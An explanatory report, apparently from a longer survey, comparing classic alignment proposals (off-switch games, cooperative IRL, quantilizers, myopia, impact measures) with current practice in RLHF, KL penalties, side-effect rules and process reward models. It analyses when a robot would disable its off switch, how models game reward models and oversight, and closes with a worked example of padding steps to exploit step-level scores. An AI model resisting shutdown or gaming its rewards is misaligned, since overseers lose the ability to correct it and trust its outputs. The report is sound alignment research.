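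This works only if the human's decision is informative. If the robot believes the switch goes off at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1, half the value of acting, and the robot should disable the switch. If the human instead makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, when the stakes are equal in both directions, a robot that favours acting will wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so a robot that is 99% sure that acting is right will not wait for a person who errs 2% of the time.

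Sometimes we would want a robot to keep people from switching it off. In an example from *The Off-Switch Game*, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The danger is that a confident but mistaken robot will treat competent adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates people's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

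### The formula inside RLHF

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought learning from comparisons to large neural networks. In experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind, a contractor watched two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of such judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to demonstrate or describe in a reward formula.

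Christiano and colleagues modeled the contractors' choices with the logistic formula given earlier for RLHF. If two clips' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring clip has a 73% chance of being picked. Chess ratings work the same way, with a gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale. The training algorithm fits the scores by making the contractors' actual choices as probable as it can. Each choice adds a loss of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave it, so at a gap of 1 the loss is 0.31 if the contractor picks the higher-scoring clip and 1.31 if not. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that contractors answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the gap.

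Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the best formal case that this is IRL. They treat anything a person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and assume that

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the robot behaviour that $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have demonstrated. For a comparison it contains two items, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to the logistic one. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do. A robot should therefore learn from being switched off in the same way as it learns from a comparison. *The Off-Switch Game* even uses the same logistic curve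 for a human who makes mistakes. If such a person is right 73% of the time in the example above, waiting is worth about 3.3, which is still more than 2.

Christiano and colleagues, the inventors of RLHF, wrote that one could regard their method as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the human can only state preferences. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, likewise reports that researchers generally formulate preference learning as an IRL problem.

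But a shared formula doesn't show that one method came from the other. Christiano and colleagues trace their basic approach to earlier work on learning from preferences, and mention IRL as an alternative that fails when people can't demonstrate the task. Although Sun and van der Schaar emphasise IRL, they list it separately from preference-based reinforcement learning when they classify methods by the data they need. They also apply the IRL label to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a definition that broad, calling RLHF a kind of IRL is defensible, but it is little evidence that developers adopted any particular proposal from 2000 or 2016.

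### What developers adopted and what they left out

A comparison of the parts is more informative than the name.

| | Cooperative IRL | RLHF in its standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anything the human does while working with the robot | Comparisons of finished answers, gathered for training |
| Human error | The designer's choice, often random slips by a mostly rational person | Random slips, more common when two answers are close |
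| Uncertainty about the reward | A probability for every candidate reward, updated throughout | One score for each answer |
| Deference at run time | Follows from the uncertainty | Whatever habits training produced |

The change of data was deliberate. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. If so, comparisons can teach a system to do things that its teachers can't, while demonstrations usually keep it near human level. Developers still use enormous quantities of demonstrations, since pretraining text and the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning are both records of what people wrote. But the model learns to imitate them, which Sun and van der Schaar distinguish from IRL, where the learner infers a reward and then maximises it. So developers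 did feed the internet into their models, as the old plan proposed, but they skipped the step of inferring human values from it and derived the learned reward from a much smaller set of judgments.

RLHF kept IRL's usual model of human error, along with its main weakness. The logistic formula assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer, which rules out the mirror-image explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann say an assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and this one is sensible, but it allows only for random mistakes. If raters consistently choose confident answers over correct ones, their comparisons will be the same as if they really preferred confidence, so the reward model will learn to reward confidence. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters will only make the scores fit the bias more closely.

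RLHF mostly dropped the uncertainty about the reward. Updating a probability for every possible reward is usually intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, so researchers often keep only the single best estimate. Christiano and colleagues went slightly further by training several reward models and showing contractors the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They described this as a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse. To train the agent, they averaged the models' scores.

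That average discards the uncertainty that the off-switch argument depends on. In the example, +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 average out to 2, so both an agent that knows the two possibilities and an agent that has only the average value the action at 2. The first agent values waiting for a perfect human at 6, because the human would block the action if it were bad. The second expects a perfect human to always approve, so it gains nothing by waiting, and if the human might wrongly block the action, waiting lowers the expected value.

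The standard recipe also involves no learning about the user's goals at run time. As Sun and van der Schaar describe it, the developer freezes the reward model and trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. (Some researchers compare this penalty to quantilizers, an older proposal for limiting how hard an AI optimises.) The reward model is usually absent when someone uses the product. The language model may still ask what a user meant, or stop when told to, because raters preferred such answers, but it has no explicit estimate of the user's reward to revise. Chan judges that reward learning became standard "in a much cruder form" than cooperative IRL, without a human acting alongside the AI.

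This also leaves an incentive to game human oversight, which cooperative IRL was supposed to remove by hiding the reward from the robot. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the robot in the cooperative game can only infer the reward from the human's behaviour. In RLHF, an answer that merely looks good to the reward model gets as much reward as one that is good.

Leike and colleagues hoped instead that, with enough of the right feedback, people could teach a reward model that resisting the off switch is bad, just as they teach it their other intentions. Off-switch problems and side effects would then disappear along with the other faults of hand-written rewards. Current practice is much closer to this approach than to the off-switch game. A model trained this way defers because its training rewarded deference, and how far that deference extends to new situations has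 to be tested. Cooperative IRL, by contrast, offered a reason to expect deference in any situation where the agent is uncertain and the human is competent.

In this report's terms, developers absorbed the idea of a learned reward and the formula that links it to human choices. IRL from demonstrations and cooperative IRL have stalled as ways to learn human values.

### Why cooperative IRL was left behind

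Some alignment researchers believe that cooperative IRL was basically the right idea, and that people abandoned it because it is fragile when the designer misspecifies something. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this fragility with a small example. An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the system uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty system therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses that action whatever the human reveals about $\theta$.

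The faulty system loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so the human would do better not to use the system. A shutdown option doesn't help, because it is worth 0 and the faulty system still prefers 2 or 54. The system is as uncertain about $\theta$ as the off-switch argument requires, but its formula is wrong for both values. Hard-coding it to obey a shutdown command gives the human a strategy worth 0.9 on average, but even that fails if the system can find a route on which the button is never available. Carey argues more broadly that a shutdown button exists for when everything else has gone wrong, whereas the theorem applies only when the designer has specified the range of possible rewards correctly.

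Later theoretical work suggests the guarantee is even narrower. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative IRL agent responds properly to shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, maximised in expectation, can satisfy all five classic criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of situations. It proposes giving the agent several separate rewards, ranked so that safety always takes priority over the task.

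Fragility is a good reason not to rely on cooperative IRL as the only safeguard, but I doubt it explains much of why companies didn't adopt it. RLHF also goes wrong when its assumptions about people are false, and companies deployed it anyway. A theory of voluntary shutdown was also less urgent for chatbots than it would be for autonomous robots, because a company can turn off a chatbot on its own servers without the model's cooperation.

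The computational obstacles were probably more important. At every step, the original method for solving the game searches over all plans that assign a human action to each possible value of $\theta$. With three human actions and ten values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such plans, before counting the robot's own actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and solved larger games, though these were still far simpler than a conversation.

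The game also assumes that people know their own reward, which is often false. For example, people don't know whether they like durian until they try it. Chan's project tried to relax this assumption, so the robot had to track what the human believed about their own tastes. The standard solvers could not handle this, so Chan trained a neural network with simulated humans, mostly on problems where someone chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs. Chan now thinks that methods of this kind, also called assistance games, were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory did not lead to much. Some researchers have continued this work. *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, trains assistants that remain uncertain about the user's goal.

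Deep learning created another difficulty, similar to the one impact measures faced. The designer of a cooperative IRL robot writes down the candidate rewards, the rule for updating beliefs and the planner that uses them, but a language-model developer writes none of these. Training searches for a network whose outputs score well, and the developer can't easily specify how that network should reason. One network might ask a question because it is tracking what the user could want, and another because questions earned high scores in similar conversations. If they give the same answers during training, training doesn't favor the first, even though only the first has the property that the off-switch argument needs. The logistic formula was much easier to adopt because a developer could use it to train a reward model without knowing how the language model reasons.

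## Other old ideas said to be in use already: bounded optimisation, short horizons and side-effect rules

Some alignment researchers say that companies also adopted two other old safety ideas, mostly by accident. One is the quantilizer, a proposal for limiting how hard an AI optimises. The other is myopia, giving an AI no reason to care about what happens after its current task. A similar case could be made for impact measures, since at least one company now instructs its models in writing to avoid side effects. In each case, it matters whether the mechanism is the same as in the original proposal, whether the original safety argument still holds, and whether developers adopted the idea for safety.

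### Quantilizers and the KL penalty

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, proposed quantilizers in 2015. An AI that picks the highest-scoring action is dangerous if the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

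This limits the harm even if the designer has no idea what the score left out. Cutting the distribution down to its top fraction $q$ makes the remaining actions at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. So if $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, and is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better while keeping harm this low in every case.

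The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution is already very safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such a distribution would come from, and cautions that a designer can keep improving performance by accepting more risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of two steps can make a harmful pair of actions $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ times as likely, which raises the bound in the example from 0.1 to 10.

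Language models seem to supply the missing distribution, because a pretrained model already imitates what people write. RLHF then usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The developer trains the new model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\ln(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the texts that the new model writes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

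$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like a quantilizer, this model favours high-scoring texts among those the starting model might have written. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

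If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula implies that no text can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. This ceiling rises very fast as the penalty weakens. Matching a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.22, and at $\beta = 0.04$ the ceiling is about 72 billion. A learned reward model may have no fixed range, in which case there is no ceiling.

Keeping the average divergence small doesn't help. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and that answer does 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.001. A new model gives that answer 1% of the time and otherwise copies the starting model.

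| | KL divergence from the starting model | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 4.6 | At most 0.1 |
| New model | 0.08 | 10 |

By this measure the new model is much closer to the starting model, yet it does 100 times as much harm as the quantilizer could. The harmful answer has become 10,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2, and that figure applies to only 1% of the new model's answers. If the harmful answer is rarer and more harmful, the harm can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

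Training would produce such a model only if the reward model gave the harmful answer a high score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when such errors make the penalty fail. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, some models can earn unlimited reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty works. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though the researchers thought the errors were probably not independent of quality. The practical danger may therefore be smaller than the theory allows, but a quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed.

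Safety was at most part of the reason for the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues note that without it, the best model under the objective would produce only the highest-scoring text, and that in practice training on reward alone makes text less fluent and less varied. Kwa and colleagues say its main purpose in RLHF is to limit the consequences of errors in the reward model, which is much closer to Taylor's concern. It may not do this well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that a KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. At the same divergence, the penalty produces higher scores from the reward model but no more of what people wanted.

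Several recent recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewards correct answers to mathematics problems and leaves out the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of thought will move far from its starting point anyway. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that when a program can check the answers, there is no learned reward model to guard against, and that dropping the penalty saves memory. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by the Skywork-OR1 project in which the penalty held the model so close to its starting point that its score on a mathematics contest stopped improving. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) calls removing the penalty "a common practice" and reports no over-optimisation from doing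 so.

However, the survey lists two projects that kept the penalty and still did well. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In one set of experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), training with a reward only at the end collapsed without the penalty. But that penalty was for diverging from the model's own latest snapshot, so it kept training stable without tying the model to where it started.

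Resetting the reference model during training also removes the remaining resemblance to a quantilizer. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest model, and connect this to methods used at DeepSeek and for the Kimi models. They prove that with a fixed reference, a basic training algorithm can almost lose a correct answer that the starting model gave at least one time in six, and then need exponentially many steps to recover it. Resets avoid this, but they also let the model move much further from the starting model. If training reaches the optimum each time, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

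Best-of-$N$ sampling, a simpler method that Huang and colleagues describe as widely used, is a better match for the quantilizer. The model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than $N$ times as likely as before, so with $N = 100$ the harm is at most 100 times what the model would do without the selection step, as with a quantilizer at $q = 0.01$. This is only reassuring if the model is trustworthy to begin with. If a developer has already trained it hard on reward, the bound is relative to the harm that the trained model would do.

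### Episodes that end with one reply

Myopia is supposed to remove the incentive for long-term plans. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown usually brings rewards later, so a system that gains nothing from later rewards has less reason to do either. In reinforcement learning, a designer can influence how far ahead a system has reason to plan by choosing the length of an episode, the stretch of behaviour over which the algorithm adds up reward.

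Suppose a chatbot can give a complete answer, which scores 0.8, or a teasing one, which scores 0.6 but prompts a follow-up question. The next reply scores 0.3 after the complete answer and 0.9 after the teasing one. Training favours the complete answer if the episode ends after one reply, but the teasing one if it covers both replies, because the total score is then 1.5 rather than 1.1.

In RLHF, an episode is usually a single reply. Kwa and colleagues model the reward as depending only on the finished text, and Huang and colleagues also assign the reward to a single complete response. A supporter of myopia would choose the same mechanism. Developers had a practical reason to choose it, because it is hard to work out which reply in a long conversation earned the reward.

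Training models as agents has made episodes longer. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model over a series of turns, with a reward only for the final outcome and no KL penalty. *KLong* (2026) reports that an agent trained to reproduce research papers took more turns as its performance improved during training. Frontier developers also train agents this way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes building interactive environments for agents on a large scale, and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to the training data and environments.

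These turns are mostly steps within one task, such as running a program and reading its output. The episode still ends when the task does, so the training gives no direct reward for influencing what the user asks for tomorrow. But in a task with hundreds of steps, an agent can earn more reward by planning ahead, for example by obtaining wider access to a file system at step 5 because it will be useful at step 50. A chatbot trained on one-reply episodes could not. Training on long agent tasks has therefore removed myopia within a task but mostly preserved it between tasks. It isn't publicly known how often frontier developers also train on episodes that span several requests from a user.

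Even one-reply episodes only determine which behaviour training rewards, so a model could still learn habits or goals that extend beyond the episode, especially from pretraining text full of people making long-term plans. The person or reward model scoring a reply may also take its later effects into account, and training would then reward the model for doing the same.

### Side-effect rules in place of a penalty

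OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, has a section requiring the model to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", while working within limits agreed with the user. Examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and expanding access to systems. The section has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies building on the model can override it. In one example, a user asks the model to delete six months of promotional emails, and the model suggests archiving them instead so the user can recover them.

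Unlike the KL penalty and one-reply episodes, the Model Spec's side-effect rules clearly exist for safety, and they address the same concerns as research on impact measures. Relative reachability penalised an agent for making states unreachable. Under the Model Spec, models should use easily reversible actions, backups and trial runs. Attainable utility preservation also penalised gains in ability, and the Model Spec forbids models from pursuing computing power, credentials or other resources as goals in themselves. When two of the highest-level rules conflict, models should default to inaction.

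An impact measure is a computed penalty, whereas a written rule relies on the model to recognise what counts as a side effect. This avoids several of the problems that held impact measures back, because developers don't have to list the possible states, define a baseline or choose auxiliary goals. A model trained on text about people's lives can treat deleting the only copy of someone's wedding photos as more serious than deleting a temporary file, although both are irreversible. It can also request confirmation before acting, which the agents in the gridworlds could not do.

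However, the rule has no counterpart to $\lambda$, the fixed weight on an impact penalty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the side-effect guidance as a rubric that the model should balance against other objectives, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively. The model has to decide how to balance them, and may weigh them differently in two similar conversations. A computed penalty also covers any change that its measure can detect, even one nobody anticipated, whereas a rule helps only if the model notices the side effect. For example, the rule won't stop an agent from running a clean-up script that the agent wrongly believes will touch only its own files.

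Training also has to make the model follow the rule. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model may behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons. An agent trained with an impact penalty can also generalise badly, but its designer can compute the penalty in a new situation and see whether it has gone up. Someone has to judge whether behaviour follows a written rule, and OpenAI has published test scenarios for this purpose.

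OpenAI could still be using a computed penalty somewhere in its training. The company says the document describes the behaviour it wants and omits the details of how it produces that behaviour, so a penalty would not appear there.

### When a new name counts as adoption

A renamed technique should count as adopted only if the argument for the original also holds for what developers run. If developers use a recognisable part of the mechanism but the argument no longer holds, the technique counts as absorbed. If their method shares only the original's aim, the technique is still stalled, even if the wording is similar.

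By this rule, developers who penalise divergence from a fixed starting model have adopted part of the quantilizer, while those who dropped the penalty or keep resetting the reference model no longer use even that part. Training chatbots on one-reply episodes counts as a limited adoption of myopia, but training agents on long tasks does not. Impact measures still count as stalled, because a rule against side effects has the same purpose but uses none of their methods.

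Motive doesn't matter under the rule, since a penalty added to keep text fluent restrains a model just as much as one added for safety. But motive does affect how long developers keep a technique they adopted by accident. When checkable answers made the KL penalty look unnecessary, developers could drop it for efficiency, without having to argue that the model would be just as safe.

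## The view that they were tried and did not work well enough: process reward models

Process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a model's chain of thought, are the only one of the five techniques that a frontier developer has publicly said it tried and gave up. DeepSeek explained why in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. On this view, PRMs were not adopted because, despite doing well in research papers, they worked less well in a developer's large-scale training than a simpler method, a program that checks the final answer.

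The view holds up well for training on problems whose answers a program can check, but less well elsewhere. The best-known results in favour of PRMs came from using them to pick the best of many finished answers, and DeepSeek agreed that they do this well. DeepSeek also judged them on performance and the computation they required, whereas safety researchers wanted them partly because they might make a model's reasoning sounder and easier for people to follow.

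### From step labels to a score

Developers usually make a PRM by fine-tuning a language model to read a problem and the first few steps of a solution, then output the probability that those steps are right. This requires a large number of steps labeled right or wrong.

One way to get labels is to pay people to check solutions. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems cut about 20% of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

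*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. It defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A second model finished the solution eight times from each step, and a program compared the results with the known answer. The label could be the fraction of attempts that succeeded, but for training the paper used a simpler rule that counted a step as good if at least one attempt succeeded.

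These labels measure whether a model can reach the right answer from a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. Suppose a step contains a mistake that the second model repairs 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so the mistake will probably get the label "good". If a problem is so hard that a correct step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, that step gets the label "bad" 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues accepted that their definition adds some noise, and found that they could still train a useful PRM on the labels.

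Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since eight attempts at each of ten steps make 80 attempts for one solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes both human labels and step-by-step sampling as too expensive to scale. Its method finds the first mistake by binary search, which takes about four checks instead of sixteen in a sixteen-step solution. The method produced more than 1.5 million labels without human involvement.

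A PRM scores each step of a solution, but ranking solutions requires a single score for each. If each step's score is the probability that it is right given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is right. Using the product penalises long solutions. Twenty steps with scores of 0.98 multiply to $0.98^{20} = 0.67$, while five steps with scores of 0.93 multiply to 0.70, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. That would be correct if the scores were accurate, because a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But if a PRM never scores even an obvious step above 0.98, the product marks down long solutions merely for their length. Wang and colleagues instead used the lowest step score, which gives 0.98 to the long solution and 0.93 to the short one. Another option is the last step's score, which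 suits a PRM that predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer.

A developer can use this number to choose among solutions in best-of-$N$ sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, or can train the model on the step scores. Training on step scores should be more efficient than training on an outcome reward, which applies to the whole solution. If a model goes wrong at step 12 of 20, an outcome reward makes the eleven good steps less likely along with the bad one, whereas a good PRM lowers the reward only from step 12 on.

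### Good results, mostly at ranking

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. In every row below, the model wrote 96 solutions and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. The outcome model in the table is a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right.

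| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answer | Right answer, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
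| Imitation, then training on the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only the final answer gave almost as many right answers as imitating people, but much worse reasoning. In one solution, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right total. The PRM and the outcome model both fixed most of this, and the differences between them are within the noise. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model had more or less learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. They suspected that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold outside mathematics.

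They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. DeepSeek's later choice fits this advice fairly well.

The result that made PRMs famous came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in May 2023. The work moved to MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in some 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. On 500 test problems, with 1,860 candidate solutions for each, the PRM picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for an outcome model and 70% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

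Safety methods often make a model perform worse, an effect known as an alignment tax, and competition discourages companies from accepting it. Process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it improved performance while rewarding reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), said that this "could increase the adoption of process supervision". The performance gain should have made process supervision more likely to be adopted than other alignment techniques.

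But the experiment behind the prediction tested PRMs only as rankers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use theirs to train the model that generated the solutions. Ranking is also expensive to offer as a product, since a company can't generate 1,860 answers to every question. It would be cheaper to train a model with a PRM once and then serve single answers, but there was much less evidence that this worked.

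Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a reward after every step, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with a learned outcome model instead raised it to 31.3%. On GSM8K, the two methods reached 84.1% and 81.8%, respectively. The gains were real but modest, and the outcome model could make mistakes too. They did not compare the process reward model with a program that simply checks the answer.

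### DeepSeek's reversal

DeepSeek had helped to develop PRMs before it dropped them, so its verdict is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity or a dislike of outside ideas. Several of the people behind Math-Shepherd worked at the company, including its first author, Peiyi Wang, who was an intern there at the time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report from the company, describes reinforcement learning with a PRM alongside the ordinary kind with one reward at the end. DeepSeek credits Wang and one other person with later creating R1-Zero, the experimental model that led to R1.

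*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero with a simple reward, based on whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests, and on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format. The reward did not assess the quality of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write much longer chains of thought and to check and revise its own work, although it was not rewarded for either.

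DeepSeek's appendix on unsuccessful attempts gives three reasons for not using a PRM. The first is that it is hard to say what a step is in general reasoning. A solution to a school problem can be split into lines, but a chain of thought from R1-Zero could run to tens of thousands of tokens and was full of false starts and second thoughts. DeepSeek doesn't spell out the consequences, but they look serious. Under Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule, every step after the first mistake is labelled wrong, even if the model notices the mistake and corrects it. And if the developer scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, one abandoned attempt limits the score of the whole solution. Such a PRM would discourage the trial and error that R1-Zero had learned.

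DeepSeek's second reason is that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. Its third reason is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Retraining the PRM to close each loophole takes more computing power and complicates training.

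The third reason also applies to learned outcome models, and DeepSeek chose not to use either kind for reasoning tasks. It used learned reward models to make R1 helpful and harmless, where no program can check the answer. Even there, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Part of the reason PRMs were not adopted is that programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, so training on those tasks can avoid learned rewards.

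Computation was also a factor. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Checking that many final answers against a key takes almost no computation, whereas a PRM would have had to process every chain of thought in full. DeepSeek concluded that the advantages of a PRM were limited compared with this extra computation.

This is better evidence than we have for the other four techniques, but it is still limited. DeepSeek's account of its PRM experiments is one paragraph without figures, so outsiders can't tell how good the PRM was, how DeepSeek combined its scores, or how far it fell behind. DeepSeek also cautions that its failures don't show that such approaches can't produce effective reasoning models.

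Other open developers also trained models without PRMs. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 in the same month and got competitive results without PRMs, tree search or a value function (a model that estimates future reward). The DAPO recipe likewise relies on a reward for correct answers. These cases show that developers could do without PRMs, but not that each team had tried one and failed.

DeepSeek did say that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best answers and at guiding a search, the uses that had made them famous. But a ranker has less room to improve the results of a stronger model. In OpenAI's 2023 test, an imperfect PRM beat majority voting by about 8 points. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems with single answers and 86.7% with majority voting, and it found the right answer at least once in 64 attempts on 90.0%. Even a perfect ranker choosing among those 64 attempts would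 therefore solve only one more of the competition's 30 problems than majority voting, which needs no extra model.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier findings that existing PRMs typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. On these harder problems, they did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

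### How a model games its step scores

DeepSeek asserted that hacking was inevitable but gave no example. Later experiments found examples, and which exploit works depends a good deal on how the developer combines the scores.

In DeepSeekMath's version, the training signal for each token is a sum over the steps that end at or after it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j \,\ge\, t} \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

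where $r_j$ is the score of the step that ends at token $j$, and $R$ contains the scores of all steps in a group of answers to the same question. Suppose the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.2. A wrong step with a score of 0.3 contributes −2, so if it comes last, training makes it less likely. Now suppose the model follows it with five harmless lines, such as restatements of the problem, each with a score of 0.9. Each line adds 1, the total for the wrong step becomes +3, and training makes the wrong step more likely. The incentive fades once padding is common enough to raise the mean, but by then the answers are longer and no better.

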